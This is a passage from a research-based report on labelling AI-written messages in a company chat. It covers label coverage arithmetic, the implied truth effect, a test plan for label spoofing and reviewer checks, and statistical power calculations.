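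An AI-writing detector is a poor substitute for ground truth, because its errors would be mixed with the channel's. In June 2026 Indicator reported that Pangram, a commercial detector, often misclassified a bot's text when the bot wrote in rhyme. If Brightmill wants to use a detector to assign labels, it can at least check for false alarms by running the detector on its chat archive from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

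Readers' impressions are also an unreliable measure of label coverage. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), one group of participants saw posts in which every AI image had a label. Afterwards, 67.3% of them said they had noticed unlabeled AI images. The question may have prompted them to say yes, but a user survey would still have given a misleading estimate of coverage.

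Comprehension and decisions should be measured separately because people can understand a label without acting differently. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read messages about public policy that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the messages changed their attitudes as much as they changed the attitudes of people who saw no label. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a study of 105 people, more detailed labels on images were clearer but didn't reduce engagement.

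### What readers can infer from a missing label

Coverage also affects how readers should interpret unlabelled messages. Suppose agents write 700 of a channel's 1,000 messages, people write the other 300, and no human message gets an AI label by mistake. If 80% of the AI messages have labels, 140 don't. That leaves 440 unlabelled messages, about 32% of them from AI.

| AI messages per 1,000 | Coverage | Unlabelled AI messages | All unlabelled messages | AI share of unlabelled messages |
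|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 80% | 140 | 440 | 32% |
| 700 | 95% | 35 | 335 | 10% |
| 950 | 95% | 47.5 | 97.5 | 49% |

The last two rows have the same coverage, but a reader who assumes that an unlabelled message is human will be wrong about one time in ten in one channel and half the time in the other. If $a$ is the share of messages that AI writes and $c$ is the coverage, the odds that an unlabelled message is from AI are

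$$\frac{a}{1-a}\,(1-c).$$

With 95% coverage, a missing label divides the odds that AI wrote a message by twenty. That is strong evidence of a human author, but when AI writes 95% of messages, the odds start at 19 to 1 and end up about even. Bringing the AI share of unlabelled messages back down to 10% would take 99.4% coverage. The last few per cent are the hardest to label because they include messages from senders who are trying to avoid the label.

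The alternative is to mark people. Let $h$ be the share of human messages that carry a "human" mark and $e$ the share of AI messages that carry it wrongly. The odds that a marked message is from AI are then

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{e}{h}.$$

A human mark is therefore better evidence of a human author than a missing AI label whenever $e/h$ is smaller than $1-c$. The AI share cancels out of this comparison, so growth in AI messages doesn't by itself make human marks more accurate than AI labels. Growth does make any difference in accuracy matter more. It also changes the amount of work, since the channel has to mark 50 human messages instead of labeling 950 AI messages.

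Suppose 80% of the 50 human messages and 1% of the 950 AI messages get the mark. About 19% of the marked messages are then from AI, which is much better than the 49% with AI labels. But if 5% of the AI messages get the mark because verified people pasted them into their own accounts, the share rises to 54%, and AI labels would have worked better.

Marking human messages is the better choice once agents write most of the messages and the channel can check that a person acted, not just who owns the account. Few chat systems can check this for ordinary messages, though Brightmill can for the finance manager's payment approvals.

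Publishers and platforms are moving towards human marks, with checks of varying strength. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects that it will be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* lets authors certify that a person wrote the text of their book, so $e$ depends on their honesty. *Press Gazette says it may be first verified 'human-made' news outlet* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a system that checks articles and images for signs of AI before publication, so $e$ depends on a detector. Press Gazette calls the verification independent, but its own joint venture with the company Flip-Pay backs the certificate.

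### The implied truth effect

Readers draw conclusions from missing labels, even though they don't do this arithmetic. The best-known evidence is *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), which showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines were tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 0.032 and raised that of untagged headlines, whether true or false, by 0.011.

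In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The researchers had stamped "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines.

| | No stamps at all | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would share a false headline with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| Would share a false headline without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| Thought unstamped headlines had passed a check | – | 38.3% | 16.0% |

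The "FALSE" stamp reduced sharing of headlines that carried it by 13.7 percentage points and increased sharing of headlines that didn't by 6.4 points. If both effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase their sharing overall. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the problem, because readers could then tell that an unstamped headline hadn't been checked.

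David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference is "actually perfectly rational", since a missing warning may mean that a story passed a check. But 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps thought that all the unstamped headlines had passed, even though the researchers had told them that unstamped headlines might be unchecked. A line on Brightmill's help page saying that no label means no declaration will therefore not be enough for everyone.

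Tests of AI labels have found a similar effect, though a smaller and less consistent one. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of which had AI-made or AI-altered images. One group saw three of those six images labelled "AI-generated", another saw three labelled "Misleading", and a third saw no labels. Participants rated whether the event in each image had really happened. Either label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and seeing labels raised the rating of unlabelled images by 0.019.

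On those figures, a platform that labelled fewer than about 17% of its AI images would make the average AI image more believable. Instagram labelled 14% in Indicator's March audit. The comparison is rough, because people who rarely see labels may infer less from a missing one. The increase in believability was clearer for genuine photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled AI images (0.011, not statistically significant), and believing a genuine photograph does no harm. Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to determine which kind of image accounts for the effect.

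*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people, which also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. By their account, the labels implied that other images were authentic but also made people more suspicious of images in general, and the two effects cancelled out.

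Believing that an image is genuine is different from believing the claim beside it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had 1,354 people in the US and the EU judge 24 posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI images. Labels helped slightly with false claims beside AI images, which people rejected 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels also rejected more true claims beside AI images and believed more false claims beside ordinary photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false, with a sensitivity index of 0.41 compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels. Lin and Zhang also found that an AI label on science posts made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

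All of these experiments used news, science or political posts, mostly from strangers. Brightmill's employees know many of the people who write to them and can ask a colleague, so the effect may be smaller in a workplace chat. It could also be larger if people assume their employer has checked everything.

### A test plan for a workplace chat

Brightmill should agree the plan with its staff in advance, including that some test messages will come without notice. The results shouldn't identify individuals to their managers, because people who fear punishment will warn each other about the tests.

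1. **Compare labels with no labels.** For eight weeks, the chat program hides AI labels from a randomly chosen half of the staff. Permissions and warnings about failed checks stay the same for everyone. Each employee receives a seeded request that company rules say they must verify, such as an agent asking them to send a price list to a new address. Sending it without verifying counts as a risky action. Each employee also receives some legitimate requests. Brightmill should hide labels only inside the company, because the law may require an agent to identify itself to outsiders.
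2. **Try to spoof the labels.** Testers put ticks in display names, paste copies of the label into messages, send pictures of labelled messages and write from lookalike domains. They record whether a false label ever appears in the protected area, and separately whether readers believe the imitations. If 60 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 5%. A method that works once needs a fix, whatever the average is.
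3. **Forward and export.** Testers send five kinds of message through six routes, including quotation, email notification and the audit export, on both a phone and a computer. That makes 60 messages. A second tester looks for each serial number and label at the far end. If agents pass messages to one another, the test should cover the whole chain, since small losses at each transfer add up.
4. **Check accessibility.** People who use screen readers, magnification or keyboard controls say who sent each of ten messages and whether anyone reviewed it, then try to find the responsible person. Their accuracy and time should be close to those of other staff.
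5. **Repeat the comparison after six months.** By then any habituation should show.

The comparison should keep agents' and people's messages mixed, as they normally are. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people, in which calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only if readers believed they were seeing both AI-written and human-written profiles. A pilot in a room full of agents could therefore miss an effect that appears in the main chat.

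The help text is worth testing too. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment in which half the respondents learn that a platform's automatic labels are sometimes wrong or missing. Brightmill could give half of its labelled group a similar notice and see whether that half treats unlabelled requests more carefully than the other half.

Step 1 includes legitimate requests because a label that made people refuse everything would also reduce risky actions. Suppose staff act on 90% of good requests and 40% of bad ones without labels, which gives a sensitivity index of 1.53. If they act on 84% of good requests and 30% of bad ones with labels, the index is 1.52, so they have become more cautious without getting any better at telling good requests from bad. If they still act on 90% of good requests but only 30% of bad ones, the index rises to 1.81, which is a real improvement.

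### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose Brightmill wants to detect a fall in risky actions from 40% without labels to 30% with them. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.45}{0.01} \approx 354.$$

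The test needs 708 people in total. If one in ten never opens the request, Brightmill needs 788, which is nearly its whole staff. Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated a minimum of 342 people per group for their experiment and aimed for 470. The realistic phishing test on Yahoo Mail users compared 94 people with 86. A test of that size would miss a fall from 40% to 30% about seven times in ten.

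Smaller effects are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would require about 1,470 people in each group. Sending each employee five requests gives some extra information, but much less than testing five times as many people, because a careless person tends to be careless every time.

Assigning whole teams instead of individuals also increases the number of people needed. If teams have ten members and teammates behave slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), Brightmill would need 45% more people, bringing the total to more than it employs. It should therefore assign individuals, even though some of them will compare screens.

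A company with 200 employees can still run the test, but its estimate of the difference will have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. It should report that range and avoid concluding that labels don't work just because the result isn't statistically significant.

The six-month review has less statistical power because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Even if a ten-point benefit had vanished, a review of Brightmill's 800 employees would have only about an even chance of detecting the loss. The review should also repeat the comprehension questions and compare long-standing staff with new staff, who haven't had time to get used to the labels.

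### Signs of failure after release

Agents may start to post through personal accounts. Brightmill might notice that its official agent accounts have stopped posting much while a few employees now send forty messages an hour, some of them at three in the morning. The access path is better evidence of agent use than the pace, as it was on the marketplace where nearly every poster's declared type was "human". Before disciplining anyone, Brightmill should find out why people stopped using the official accounts. If those accounts take two weeks to approve, or nobody reads their messages, the design has led people to use personal accounts instead.

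Declarations may also fall after a penalty. Suppose a manager reprimands someone for an AI-drafted report, and over the next month the number of messages declared as AI-drafted halves. People may have stopped using AI or just stopped admitting it. Brightmill can tell which by checking total use of the company's writing assistant. If that hasn't changed, people are hiding their AI use.

Research on disclosure suggests this worry is realistic. *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that a crowdfunding platform's mandatory AI disclosure made projects less likely to succeed, especially when creators revealed heavy AI use. Most freelancers interviewed for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) disclosed AI use only when a client asked, and a few avoided disclosing it at all, partly because they feared losing trust or future contracts.

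People may keep disclosing AI use but describe it more vaguely. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of disclosure statements by authors, talked about keeping them "high level" or mentioning AI only if its role was substantial. Brightmill should therefore track which labels people choose as well as how often they use them. If people switch from "Drafted by AI" to "Edited with AI" while the assistant's logs show the same amount of drafting, the labels have become less accurate. The cause may be the wording, since respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) worried that a plain AI label would make people think they had done no work themselves. Many were more willing to disclose if they could explain how they had used AI.

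Finally, reviewers may approve labelled requests without checking them. An approval rate near 100% could mean this, or it could mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Brightmill can find out by planting obvious errors, such as a delivery date in the past, in ten of the requests that a reviewer receives over a month, and cancelling any approved ones before they take effect. A reviewer who misses all ten probably catches fewer than about a quarter of such errors. Until their catch rate improves, the chat shouldn't label anything as "reviewed by" that person, and Brightmill should send them fewer requests.
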